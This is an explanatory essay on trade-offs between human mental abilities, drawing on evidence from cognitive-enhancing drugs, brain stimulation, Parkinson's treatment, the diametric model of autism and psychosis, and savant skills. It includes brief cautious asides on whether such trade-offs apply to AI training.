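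Another answer is that evolution could not have produced the change. It works in small steps, so it can get stuck where every small step makes things worse. For example, a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, so natural selection may be unable to shrink it away. A surgeon can remove it all at once. The last answer is that people want things that evolution does not favour. Contraception is useful to many people, but natural selection is unlikely to have favoured an easy way to switch off reproduction.

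In the calorie example, the drawback is real but no mental ability has to suffer. Evolutionary reasoning predicts a drawback of some kind, which may be in energy use, health or fertility. Bostrom and colleagues treat stimulants differently, writing that methylphenidate and amphetamine can help people concentrate while reducing more relaxed thinking and awareness of their surroundings. An office worker may gladly accept this loss, though it would have endangered someone who had to watch for predators. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because scientists don't fully understand what sleep does.

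We can use the challenge to judge whether a benefit without a serious drawback is plausible, but not to predict which faculty will suffer or by how much. If we cannot answer it, we may just not know enough about how the trait evolved.

Some of this reasoning could apply to AI, because training, like natural selection, adjusts a system to do well on a mixture of tasks. If training had found the best balance possible with a fixed set of weights, improving the model further on one task would make it worse at others. But training may not find this balance, and developers can add more weights to a model much more easily than anyone could expand a brain.

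### Electrical stimulation and learning new numbers

In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh published an experiment in which improving either of two abilities harmed the other. According to Time magazine, 19 young adults spent two hours a day for six days learning unfamiliar symbols that stood for numbers. One group received 20 minutes of weak electric current over the posterior parietal cortex, which is towards the back of the head and is important for processing numbers. Another group received it over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is behind the forehead and has a more general role in learning. A third group felt the same tingling but received no effective stimulation.

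To test learning, the researchers measured how quickly people could tell which of two symbols stood for the larger number. To test whether this knowledge had become automatic, they printed one symbol larger than the other and asked people to judge the printed size and ignore the number. Someone who knows the symbols very well is slower at this when size and number conflict, just as most of us would be slower to say that a small 9 is smaller on the page than a large 2. A longer delay therefore indicates more automatic knowledge.

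According to Lazzaro, Fucà and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, the parietal group learned the symbols fastest but developed less automatic knowledge of them, while the prefrontal group learned more slowly but developed more automatic knowledge. Neither kind of stimulation affected performance with ordinary numbers.

The opposite effects at the two sites are hard to explain by tiredness or discomfort, which should have affected both groups in the same way. But the 19 participants were split into three groups of only about six, so one or two unusual learners could have changed the result. Making knowledge less automatic may also not always be a loss, since it makes the numbers easier to ignore when they don't matter.

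*Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence* (Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues, 2010) reports an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that partly supports this. Its participants also trained on artificial symbols for six days with a current across the parietal lobes. Automatic processing improved when the current ran in one direction and worsened when it ran in the other. The parietal group in the 2013 study received the current in the harmful direction. Stimulating this region therefore doesn't have to make knowledge less automatic, and whether it does depends on how researchers apply the current.

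Lazzaro and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of electrical stimulation and numerical ability, of which 20 reported improvements. None of the other nine reports on basic number processing repeated the 2013 comparison of two sites on learning and automaticity, and related results are mixed. The direction of current that helped automatic processing in 2010 slowed people's comparisons of ordinary numbers in a later experiment. The studies had 37 participants on average, and the smallest had six. Only about eight of the 26 looked for effects on skills that people had not practised. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence that stimulation does not harm other abilities, because most of the researchers did not look for such harm. Small studies may also be easier to publish when they find a benefit.

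In one study in the review, researchers identified in advance who would benefit. They first scanned volunteers' brains during mental arithmetic. A current across the parietal lobes later sped up calculation in people who relied mainly on the left side, but had no significant effect on people who used both sides. This suggests that measuring the relevant brain activity may be a better guide than a general ability test, although the researchers predicted a benefit and not a side effect.

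### Focus against flexibility

Someone holding a telephone number in mind has to ignore nearby conversations. If they learn that the last two digits were wrong, they also have to replace them. People need both abilities, but anything that protects a memory from distraction may also make it harder to update.

Colzato and colleagues call the balance between these demands metacontrol. They contrast persistence (concentrating on one goal and the information relevant to it) with flexibility (being open to other information and ready to change plans). In their account, persistence probably depends mainly on the prefrontal cortex, and flexibility on the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. They suggest the balance depends on how strongly relevant signals stand out from random brain activity. A clearer signal supports persistence, while more noise makes behaviour more variable, which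 can help someone notice an alternative.

Metacontrol makes a more useful prediction than the general idea of competition because it specifies which ability should suffer. Fallon and colleagues reported in 2017 that methylphenidate helps people resist distraction but impairs updating, which appears to support the prediction. If they had tested only resistance to distraction, they would have reported an improvement in working memory and missed the impairment.

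Even here, the prediction has limits. According to Colzato and colleagues, experience with a task can reverse methylphenidate's effects, so the drug might shift the balance in opposite directions in beginners and practised people. Timing can matter as much, because memory involves several processes and a drug can help one while harming another. Diazepam (Valium), for example, impairs memory if people take it before learning something but improves it if they take it afterwards.

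Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for sleep disorders, can keep the performance of sleep-deprived people close to normal, but it also seems to make them more likely to overestimate that performance. Judging one's own performance is a separate ability from doing the task, so a test of alertness would not detect this loss.

Any system that stores information must either keep or replace it, so an AI agent may also face a conflict between persistence and flexibility. Drug experiments can't show whether it does.

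### Stimulants and harder problems

Most drug trials use short tests of attention, memory or reaction time. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem, which was meant to be closer to the problems people face at work. A person sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to find the most valuable set that a bag can carry. The obvious method, to keep adding the item with the best value for its weight, often fails. For example, if a bag holds 10 kg, a 6 kg item worth $66 has a better value for its weight than either of two 5 kg items worth $50 each, but it leaves no room for them, and together they are worth $100.

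Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they took a different treatment, either 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in an order that varied between people. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which treatment it was. Ninety minutes after each dose, the volunteers tried each of eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

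The researchers expected the drugs to increase motivation and effort, and so improve performance. The volunteers did try harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in or out of the bag. Modafinil's effects on both measures were smaller and not statistically significant. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as people on the placebo did on the hardest.

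Despite the extra effort, volunteers still found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The average value of the items they chose fell slightly, apparently by about 0.3% of the best possible value. The drugs had a larger effect on the quality of effort. Each move added less value with all three drugs, and the average fall equalled the effect of raising a problem's difficulty by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The first full bag people packed also shared fewer items with the best solution. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people more persistent but less systematic.

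They also report that people whose moves added more value than average on the placebo tended to be below average on each drug, while those below average on the placebo tended to be above average on the drugs. The correlation between a person's results on the drug and on the placebo was −0.55 for modafinil, −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine.

Bowman and colleagues argue that this can't be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because they randomised the order of the drugs. Random order doesn't rule it out, since some of the people who did well on the placebo were just lucky that day. But luck alone should move a correlation towards zero, not below it, so the negative correlations do suggest that the drugs had an effect. "Reversal" overstates that effect, though. For methylphenidate, the fitted line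 had a slope of −0.13, so someone whose moves added one unit more than average on the placebo would be expected to add 0.13 units less than average on the drug. The drug mostly brought good and bad performers close to the average.

We would expect this narrowing if people started at different points on an inverted U, but Bowman and colleagues explain it differently. They suggest that random searching most harmed people who normally searched well, while weaker performers gained from spending more time. Either way, volunteers put in more effort of lower quality within a single task, so the main result does not show that a gain in one faculty caused a loss in another. The result also comes from single doses at the high end of normal medical use, taken by people with no history of taking such drugs.

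The experiment also shows how hard such effects are to predict. Volunteers took four standard tests of reaction time, planning, spatial working memory and the ability to stop a movement. Scores for working memory and simple reaction time were related to performance on the knapsack problems, but none of the four scores predicted how a drug would affect that performance. The drug's effect on the four tests didn't predict it either. With only 40 people, a correlation has to be about 0.31 or more to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a weaker one.

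Knowing how a drug works did not help much in predicting its effects either. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. Dextroamphetamine's effects were much more like those of modafinil, with a correlation of 0.70, though scientists are less sure how modafinil works.

### Parkinson's drugs and compulsive gambling

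None of these experiments measured whether a drug changed what people wanted. The nearest evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, which gradually destroys dopamine-producing cells that the brain needs to control movement. Doctors treat it with L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors. These drugs help patients move, but some begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

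According to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, the first report of compulsive gambling in patients on these drugs appeared in 2000. The result surprised many doctors because people with Parkinson's disease had a reputation for being cautious, hard-working and uninterested in novelty, and so seemed unlikely to develop addictions.

One explanation, the "overdose" account, applies the inverted U to different parts of the same brain. Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine pathway that controls movement more than the one involved in motivation and reward, at least in the early stages. A dose large enough to restore the movement pathway to normal can therefore push the reward pathway past its best level. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*, also link compulsive behaviour to the drugs' action on the reward pathway. But *Impulse Control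 Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2021 review, describes the mechanism as still not well understood, although the brain's systems for reward and inhibition are clearly involved.

In *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) found that estimates of how many patients are affected ranged from 2.6% to 34.8% across studies. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of people with the disease had at least one such behaviour. The most common were binge eating (23.2%), compulsive shopping (15.1%) and excessive devotion to a hobby (14.7%), while 4.2% had a gambling problem. The survey's total is probably high because it counted a wide range of behaviours, including hobbies and overuse of the medication itself.

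Rates of problem gambling alone are easier to compare with those in the general population. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives a range of 1.7% to 6.1% for people with Parkinson's disease and 0.9% to 2.5% for the general public. The ranges overlap, so the exact difference is unclear, and most patients never develop the problem.

Patients with the disease also differ from other people in ways besides their medication, so comparisons between patients on different drugs are more informative. In the PRISM survey, all of these behaviours were more common among people taking dopamine agonists than among people who had never taken them. Most were also more common among current users than former users, which suggests that the behaviour may fade when patients stop taking the drug. Doctors don't prescribe these drugs at random, though, so some of the difference may come from which patients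 receive them.

The patients' goals may not have changed. A man who gambles away his savings may still want to keep them, but fail to resist an impulse he would rather not have. His considered aims would then be the same as before, but they would have less influence on what he does. This is still closer to unstable goals than a poor memory score is, because the drug affects what he pursues and not just how well he pursues it.

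The gain that accompanies this change is in movement, and it restores a lost ability instead of raising a normal one. The Parkinson's evidence therefore suggests that when one chemical signal serves both movement and motivation, a treatment aimed at one can upset the other, not that becoming more intelligent disturbs a person's goals. Language models have no dopamine and no pathways unevenly damaged by disease, so the finding does not transfer to them directly. To make a similar argument about AI, researchers would have to find a part of a model that affects both its abilities and its aims.

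Doctors can now predict this side effect to some extent. Taking a dopamine agonist is the strongest known risk factor. Patients are also at greater risk if they developed Parkinson's disease young, have a personal or family history of drug or alcohol abuse, suffer from depression, or are unusually impulsive and fond of novelty. Apart from early onset, much the same characteristics make people without Parkinson's disease vulnerable to gambling.

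## The diametric model of autism and psychosis

The diametric model describes a possible trade-off between understanding people and understanding things, which arises as the brain develops. Autism and psychosis would lie at opposite extremes of this trade-off, so too much of a mental ability could be as disabling as too little.

Autistic people find social interaction and communication difficult, and tend to have repetitive habits and narrow, intense interests. People with psychosis have experiences or beliefs that others don't share. Psychiatrists divide the symptoms of schizophrenia, the best-studied psychotic disorder, into positive symptoms, which add something to ordinary experience (such as hallucinations and delusions), negative symptoms, which take something away (such as social withdrawal and flat emotions), and disorganised symptoms, such as odd speech. Many people without any disorder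 have mild versions of these symptoms, which psychologists call schizotypy.

### From too little mind-reading to too much

The evolutionary biologist Bernard Crespi and the sociologist Christopher Badcock proposed the diametric model in *Psychosis and autism as diametrical disorders of the social brain* (2008). They distinguish mentalising, or working out what people think, feel and intend, from mechanistic thinking, which deals with the physical world. They argue that mentalising is under-developed in autism and over-developed in psychosis, with most people somewhere in between, and that mechanistic thinking follows the opposite pattern.

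Suppose two colleagues stop talking when a third walks in. Someone who mentalises very little may not notice anything that needs explaining. Most people would briefly wonder what they had interrupted. Someone who mentalises far too much may conclude that the two are plotting against them.

Crespi and Badcock list more than twenty traits in which they see an opposition of this kind. These are some of the main ones:

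| | Autism | Psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Avoiding people's eyes and not following their gaze | Over-reacting to gaze; feeling watched |
| Other people's intentions | Missing them | Seeing hostile or loving intentions that aren't there |
| Agency | A weak sense of oneself as someone who acts on the world | An inflated sense of one's own importance |
| Language | Taking words literally; little or no inner speech | Reading too much into words; hearing voices |
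| Brain growth | Fast in early childhood, giving a larger brain | Slow, giving a smaller brain |
| Relative strength | Shapes and space | Words |

The evidence for these contrasts is uneven. Schizophrenia is fairly consistently associated with low birth weight, but autistic babies were heavier than average in some studies, no different in others and lighter in one. Some of the contrasts also compare a poor test result, such as failing to work out someone's intentions, with a symptom, such as a delusion of persecution. To show that two groups are opposites, researchers have to give both the same test and find one group above the ordinary range and the other below it.

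### The claim about imprinted genes

Crespi and Badcock also make a narrower claim about the cause, known as the imprinted brain hypothesis. People inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and use both. About 1% of genes are imprinted, meaning that the body silences the copy from one particular parent.

The leading explanation for imprinting is a conflict between the parents' genes. Because a mother may have children by more than one man, a father's genes can gain if his child takes more than its share of her food and care, while her genes do better if she saves some for her other children. As this theory predicts, imprinted genes that work only when they come from the father tend to promote growth, and those that work only when they come from the mother tend to restrain it. Many of these genes are active in the brain. Crespi and Badcock suggest that too much influence from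 the father's genes makes the brain grow too fast and pushes a child towards autism, while too much influence from the mother's genes slows its growth and pushes the child towards psychosis.

Autism and psychosis could be opposites even if the imprinting explanation were wrong. Crespi and Badcock accept that both conditions have many causes and present imprinting as only one of them.

Some evidence for the diametric model comes from two rare syndromes caused by opposite faults in a group of imprinted genes on chromosome 15. In Prader-Willi syndrome the balance shifts towards the mother's genes, and in Angelman syndrome it shifts towards the father's. As the model predicts, psychosis is common in Prader-Willi syndrome. It affected 61% of people who inherited both copies of the chromosome from their mother, compared with 17% of those missing part of their father's copy, in whom the imbalance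 is smaller. In two studies of Angelman syndrome, 42% and 48% of patients met the criteria for autism.

But people with Prader-Willi syndrome often have autistic symptoms too. These symptoms are about twice as common in people with two maternal copies, who should be the furthest from autism under the model. Crespi and Badcock suggest that the symptoms are early signs of schizophrenia rather than autism. Children with Angelman syndrome also develop unusually small heads, which does not fit the link between autism and fast brain growth. As Crespi and Badcock acknowledge, both genetic faults are so drastic that they probably do damage unrelated to the balance between the parents' genes.

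### Predictions about traits and diagnoses

In its simplest form, the model predicts that people with more autistic traits will have fewer psychotic ones, and that few people will have both conditions. A gene variant that makes one condition more likely should make the other less likely. People prone to psychosis should be relatively good at working out what others are thinking and relatively bad at tasks such as rotating shapes in their heads, and autistic people should show the reverse. People with a balance of both tendencies should cope better than those who lean strongly either way.

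In 2008 the rates of diagnosis seemed to fit the diametric model. Crespi and Badcock cite a study that found one case of schizophrenia among 163 autistic adolescents and adults, a rate no higher than that in the general population.

Later research suggests instead that people with one condition are more likely to have the other. *The association between autism and psychosis* (Miles, Golm and Palmer‐Cooper, 2025) combined 63 papers covering about 6.9 million people. In the 17 papers on diagnoses, people with one condition had about seven times the usual odds of having the other. If 1% of the population had a psychotic disorder, this would mean that between 6% and 7% of autistic people had one. The sevenfold estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 13.4. One study found odds 204 times higher, while a few found slightly lower odds than usual. Studies that found weaker links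 may also have gone unpublished. But *Autistic traits in psychotic disorders* reports that long-term studies of health registers also support an increased risk.

Autistic and psychotic traits also rise together in the general population. Miles and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.435 between them. It was strongest for negative psychotic traits, at about 0.50, and weakest for positive ones, at 0.274. The figure for positive traits matters most for the diametric model, because delusions and unusual perceptions are the supposed opposite of autism. The simple version of the model requires a negative correlation, but values in the individual studies ranged from 0.07 to 0.51.

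### Overlapping questionnaires and mistaken diagnoses

Some of this agreement may come from overlap between the questionnaires. Those for autistic traits cover social skills and communication, and those for schizotypy cover social anxiety and close friendships, so a shy person will score highly on both. Miles and colleagues found that 60% of the studies of traits used versions of the same two questionnaires, and they think the overlap partly explains the correlation.

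People may also misunderstand the questions. Miles (2026), a doctoral thesis also called *The association between autism and psychosis*, found that both autistic and non-autistic people often misread more than half of the items in a common schizotypy questionnaire. For example, an autistic person who attracts stares could, without being paranoid, truthfully say that strangers watch them.

The overlap in social questions explains the strong link with negative traits better than the link with positive ones, since questions about magical thinking have little to do with shyness. Misreading could have inflated the correlation for positive traits, but the simple version of the model would hold only if correcting for it lowered the correlation from 0.27 to below zero.

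Doctors can confuse the two conditions too. They may mistake an autistic person's talking to themselves for a sign of hearing voices, or an intense interest for a delusion. In a commentary printed with Crespi and Badcock's article, Sylvie Tordjman cites a study in which seven of 14 autistic men met the criteria for schizophrenia, mainly because of negative symptoms, while none of 14 men with paranoid schizophrenia met the criteria for autism.

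Even so, misdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole association. Miles and colleagues cite evidence that people with early warning signs of psychosis develop the full disorder at similar rates whether or not they are autistic. If the signs in autistic people were mostly autism that doctors had misread, the autistic group should develop psychosis less often.

### Looking for a hidden opposition

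The model's defenders also argue that autism and psychosis share a general liability to social difficulties, which could hide an opposition between them as general ability can hide a trade-off between two skills. By the formula for two skills, a correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a hidden opposition whose variance is a bit over half that of the shared liability.

In *How Are Autism and Schizotypy Related?* (2013), Dinsdale, Hurd and colleagues, including Crespi, looked for an axis with autistic traits at one end and schizotypal traits at the other. They gave 605 students questionnaires with five scales for autistic traits and seven for schizotypy. The first principal component explained 29% of the variance and mostly reflected social difficulties measured by both sets of scales. The second explained 15% and had magical thinking and unusual perceptions at one end, and poor social skills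 and limited imagination at the other. Data from 662 people in Japan gave a similar result.

Some opposition was bound to appear, as it did when Krakauer removed the general factor from AI benchmark scores. But the calculation does not determine which scales fall on which side, and most fell where the model predicts. The main exception was attention to detail, an autistic trait that fell on the psychotic side in both samples.

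Dinsdale and colleagues therefore checked the second component against two other measures. People towards the autistic end should have been better at mental rotation, but the correlation was only 0.03. People towards the psychotic end had a weaker hand preference, as expected, but this correlation was also tiny (−0.08). Mental rotation correlated weakly with the first component (0.11), which the researchers took as a sign of a trade-off between social and spatial skills, though this was not the trade-off they had set out to test.

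Another study involving Crespi, *Losing one's religion* (Smith, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives the model some support. It surveyed 2,091 people, most of them students, and about a quarter said they had had a life-changing religious or spiritual experience. This group had fewer autistic social traits and higher positive schizotypy than the rest, which makes sense if mentalising helps people sense a mind behind events. But two traits can have opposite effects on something without being opposites themselves. For example, wealth makes people more likely to travel and illness makes them less likely to, but many people are both rich and ill.

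### People with both sets of traits

The original model puts autism and psychosis at opposite ends of one line, which leaves little room for people with strong traits of both. In *Psychosocial functioning in the balance between autism and psychosis*, Abu-Akel, Wood and colleagues (2022) revised the model so that autistic and psychotic traits can vary separately. In their version, people cope better when the two are roughly in balance than when one is much stronger.

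They tested this in 299 people with long-standing schizophrenia and 99 people in a first episode of psychosis. In both groups, people with more severe positive symptoms tended to function worse socially and at work, but this link was weaker among those with more autistic traits. In the first group, the drop in functioning associated with each standard deviation of positive symptoms was about two points smaller for every additional standard deviation of autistic traits. In the second group, it was nearly four points smaller, on a different scale.

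This doesn't mean that more symptoms are better. In the group with long-standing schizophrenia, people with low levels of both functioned better than people with high levels of both.

The study also may not have separated autistic traits from symptoms of schizophrenia. Its score for autistic traits came from the same psychiatric assessment as its score for positive symptoms, and six of the eight items came from the section on negative symptoms. The results might therefore reflect a balance between positive and negative symptoms of schizophrenia. Abu-Akel and colleagues reply that the score agrees with established autism assessments, including one based on parents' accounts of early childhood. The protective pattern also came from repetitive behaviour and narrow interests, not from social difficulties, which fits poorly with a model that centres on mentalising. The researchers suggest that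 a preference for predictable patterns may steady people who see hidden meanings everywhere.

Direct tests of social understanding have given conflicting results. An earlier study by Abu-Akel and colleagues found that people high in both autistic and psychotic traits did about as well as people low in both. *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences* found that the two kinds of experience were unrelated to young adolescents' performance, whether separately or in combination.

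### Genetic evidence

Abu-Akel and colleagues also looked at ten rare genetic variants, each a missing or duplicated stretch of DNA, in 139 healthy carriers. Some of these variants greatly raise the risk of both autism and psychosis. If the two conditions were simple genetic opposites, a variant that raised the risk of one should lower the risk of the other. Miles and colleagues likewise cite several studies that found genetic abnormalities common to both conditions.

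The variants fit the revised model better. Variants with similar risks for both conditions generally impaired carriers' daily functioning less than variants that mainly raised the risk of one. But there were only ten variants, and one clearly broke the pattern.

Most people with either condition have none of these rare variants. Researchers can also add up the small effects of many common variants to give each person a polygenic score. de Wit, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, reviewed 72 studies of the score for autism. The score's correlation with an autism diagnosis was 0.158, which accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation. Its median correlation across all outcomes was 0.03. A score this weak is of little use for testing whether the genes involved in autism improve spatial skills or weaken mentalising.

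The diametric model is about the balance between two kinds of thinking, not overall ability, so genetic links between either condition and specific skills would test it better than links with general intelligence, which would be a poor test. Crespi (2015), in *The Evolutionary Etiologies of Autism Spectrum and Psychotic-Affective Spectrum Disorders*, cites a study in which people with a greater inherited risk of schizophrenia, judging by family history, tended to have stronger verbal skills relative to their spatial skills. The model predicts this, although verbal skill is not the same as skill at inferring what other people think and feel.

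### Do people with psychosis read minds too much?

Katharine Thakkar, Natasha Matthews and Sohee Park raised a more basic objection in 2008, in another commentary on Crespi and Badcock's article. They pointed out that people with schizophrenia, like autistic people, tend to do badly on tests of mentalising. Poor results are linked more consistently to negative symptoms than to positive ones, yet the model largely leaves out negative symptoms, which last longer and respond less to treatment. Paranoia looks most like excessive mentalising, but the evidence linking it to test results was inconclusive. They also asked where Sherlock Holmes would fit in the model, since someone who deliberately reads people exceptionally well ought to benefit from the skill.

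Crespi and Badcock replied that they had never expected people with psychosis to be better at mentalising in general. Eyes see badly if they are either too sensitive to light or not sensitive enough. Similarly, they argued, too much mentalising can lead people to misunderstand others or avoid company, which may look very like autism.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the model harder to test because the model now rules out very little. Low mentalising scores now fit both autism and psychosis. If autistic and psychotic traits rise together, a shared liability can explain it. If someone has both diagnoses, a doctor may have misdiagnosed them, or they may be one of the cases the revised model allows for.

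The diametric model would be easier to test if researchers looked at the kinds of mistakes people make, and not just how many. Researchers could show people short films in which two triangles either drift about at random or chase each other. People who mentalise too little should miss the chases, and people who mentalise too much should see chases in the random films. If people with psychosis mostly missed the chases, the model would be wrong about them. Crespi and Badcock cite some studies of this kind, which found that people with schizophrenia tend to think others are looking at them when they are not. This is a different mistake from failing to notice where someone is looking.

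Supporters would also need to say in advance which other abilities should correlate with the hidden opposition, and to count a failed prediction as evidence against the model. Dinsdale and colleagues made such a prediction about mental rotation, and it failed.

### Differences between people, not changes within them

The diametric model describes how people come to differ as they develop. Even if it is correct, it doesn't imply that teaching someone to understand other people's minds better would weaken their understanding of machines.

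The strengths and weaknesses in autism may not come from a trade-off. Crespi gives several possible reasons why some autistic people have strong non-social skills. An early fascination with objects might draw attention away from people, or the skills might develop to make up for weak social understanding, as hearing may improve in someone who is blind. The skills might also have a different cause from the social difficulties, or help people cope with stress.

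*Testing the 'Extreme Female Brain' Theory of Psychosis* raises the further problem that autism is lifelong while psychosis is often temporary. But because positive symptoms come and go, researchers could test the same patients during and after an episode to see whether their mechanistic skills are worse when their mentalising is most excessive. They would have to allow for medication and the general effects of being ill.

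The model is not about goals either. A woman who believes her neighbours are poisoning her may do things that seem bizarre, but she wants to be safe, like anyone else.

The proposed cause, competition between parents' genes to influence a child's growth, has no counterpart in AI. We therefore can't infer from the human evidence whether training a language model to understand people would make it worse at physics.

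## Savant skills: exceptional talent beside disability

A savant is someone with autism, another disability or a brain disease who has a talent far above their other abilities. Savants look like strong evidence for trade-offs between abilities, because a person who can hardly hold a conversation may draw or play the piano better than most adults. *Savant Syndrome* (Treffert, 2013) describes Leslie Lemke, a pianist with a mental disability and impaired vision, who at 14 played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto after hearing it once in a television film.

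Most savant skills are in music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial tasks, or calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date). Pring reports in *Savant Talent* that one calendar calculator took 1.9 seconds to give the day for 15 December 1964, and another took 50.8 seconds for 7 January 613. Treffert places savants on a rough scale. The most common kind know a great deal about something narrow, such as bus timetables or number plates. Others have a talent that stands out even among people without disabilities, and a very few would be called prodigies if they had no disability.

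### How common savant skills are

About half of known savants are autistic. Estimates of how many autistic people are savants vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, set their own result beside earlier ones, including these:

| What counted | Autistic people studied | Share with a skill |
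|---|---|---|
| Any "special abilities" that parents mentioned in a postal survey | 540 | 10% |
| A current skill above the person's general level and above what is normal for their age | 254 | 13% |
| An outstanding skill reported by parents, or an exceptional score on part of an IQ test | 137 | 28.5% |
| A skill that was outstanding given the child's general functioning | 125 | 42% |
| A skill above the person's general level and above what is normal for their age, now or in the past | 254 | 62.6% |
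| Unusually good memory, according to parents | 51 | 71% |

The 13% and 62.6% figures come from versions of the same interview with parents. Meilleur and colleagues, who found the higher figure, note that it includes skills people had since lost. But only about 5% of people had lost all their skills, so this cannot explain most of the gap. Their participants also had a higher average IQ (87 versus 73), and people with special skills tended to have higher IQs than those without.

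### Talent released by a loss

In *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (2009), the neuroscientist Allan Snyder argues that everyone has the raw information behind savant skills but few people can use it. Most of us quickly recognise a dog as a dog and lose track of its exact lines and shadows, which is why we draw it badly. Snyder thinks the brain areas that deal with meaning normally suppress this detail. In savants the suppression fails, so they see the parts more clearly but are worse at grasping the whole. Treffert also thinks that damage to one area of the brain, often on the left side, can release abilities in another.

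The psychologists Happé and Vital have suggested a different trade-off, in which autistic people who take little interest in others may have more time and mental capacity left for a hobby.

These accounts make different predictions. If Snyder is right, damaging or temporarily suppressing the relevant part of the brain should bring out a talent quickly, without years of practice. If talent depends on mental capacity that would otherwise go to social life, autistic savants should tend to have weaker social skills than other autistic people.

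### New talents after dementia or injury

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the front and sides of the brain, and a few patients take up art as it progresses. In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 689 patients with this and related conditions. They found 17 (2.5%) who had started making visual art, greatly increased their output or changed their style. Only eight of them were entirely new to art. The rate was 6.7% among patients with the form of the disease that destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean, and this higher rate fits Snyder's account.

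The researchers matched each of the 17 with three similar patients who had not taken up art, and found no difference between the groups in where the brain had shrunk. In healthy people, activity in the areas damaged in these patients tends to fall when activity rises in a visual area at the back of the brain, so the damaged areas may normally suppress activity in the visual area. All 17 artistic patients had damage in areas that show this pattern, but so did 45 of the 51 others. Such damage may help to release an interest in art, but it is clearly not enough on its own. The artistic patients also had better memories than the matched patients, which means that the talent did not appear in the people who had lost most.

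Patients who make more art do not necessarily make better art. In *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind*, expert artists judged one patient's drawings. Many found them beautiful, but they also described them as simple and childlike, and their scores varied widely. *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* (2025) describes patients who become obsessed with their art and compulsively repeat the same compositions. These patients are relevant to the question of goals because the disease has changed what they want to do. But brain damage could produce the new motivation directly, so we can't conclude that a growing talent disturbed their goals.

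The evidence from head injuries is weaker. *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes* (Hoffmann, King and Ross, 2026) lists nine of 73 patients at a clinic as having "superlative" abilities. One of them did stand-up comedy, one produced music and language with AI's help, and one reported premonitions. Other reports describe a single person. For example, *Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury* (Kunadia, Aughtman and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient who took up painting, music, cooking and philosophy.

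Treffert says that most people who became savants after an injury or illness lost some other ability, though some lost nothing. But brain injuries often damage abilities whether or not a talent appears, so a loss alongside a gain does not show that one caused the other. In *The Sudden Savant* (2021), Treffert and Ries describe 11 people who said they had suddenly acquired a talent with no apparent injury or disability. If these accounts are accurate, a new talent does not require damage. But the accounts are self-reported, and three of the 11 people had already been interested in the skill.

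### Nadia's drawings

The best-known case of a talent that faded is Nadia, an autistic girl whom the psychologist Lorna Selfe described in 1977. According to Pring, Nadia began to draw with accurate perspective and proportions at three and a half, when she had no language. Most children scribble first and learn these techniques much later, if at all.

At school, Nadia had intensive help with language and learned to speak in sentences of two or three words. She also began to draw like a much younger child. For a time she still drew realistically too, sometimes using both styles on the same sheet of paper, but she gradually lost that ability. In a 2011 follow-up, which Treffert quotes, Selfe wrote that Nadia was middle-aged, lived in a care home and had refused to draw for many years.

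Learning language may not have caused Nadia's drawing to decline. She also grew older, went to a new school and stopped drawing. Any of these could have made her worse at it, so nobody can know what would have happened without the language lessons. Selfe also doubted that the drawings had ever been a substitute for speech. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, she wrote that Nadia often drew alone and took no interest in how others reacted.

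Other savants have kept their talents. Treffert calls Nadia an exception and says that, in his experience, training a savant's talent also improves their language and social skills. This is one doctor's impression, and he doesn't compare them with untrained savants. Meilleur and colleagues found that between 5% and 22% of people had lost a skill, depending on its type, but did not establish whether their other abilities had grown in the meantime. Some early talents, such as reading at three, may seem to disappear because other children catch up.

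### Attempts to switch savant skills on

Snyder and his colleagues tried to produce savant-like skills in healthy people. They used slow magnetic pulses to suppress the left anterior temporal lobe, an area near the left temple that helps people understand what words and objects mean.

In one experiment, 11 people drew animals or faces from memory before, during and after 15 minutes of stimulation. The style of four people's drawings changed markedly. Two of those four also got better at spotting a repeated word in a familiar proverb. In another experiment, 12 people saw between 50 and 150 items on a screen for 1.5 seconds and guessed how many there were. Ten guessed more accurately just after the stimulation, and eight of those ten were less accurate again an hour later. None of the eight showed the same pattern after a sham treatment. A third experiment, with 14 people, found 36% fewer false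 memories after stimulation and no loss of true ones.

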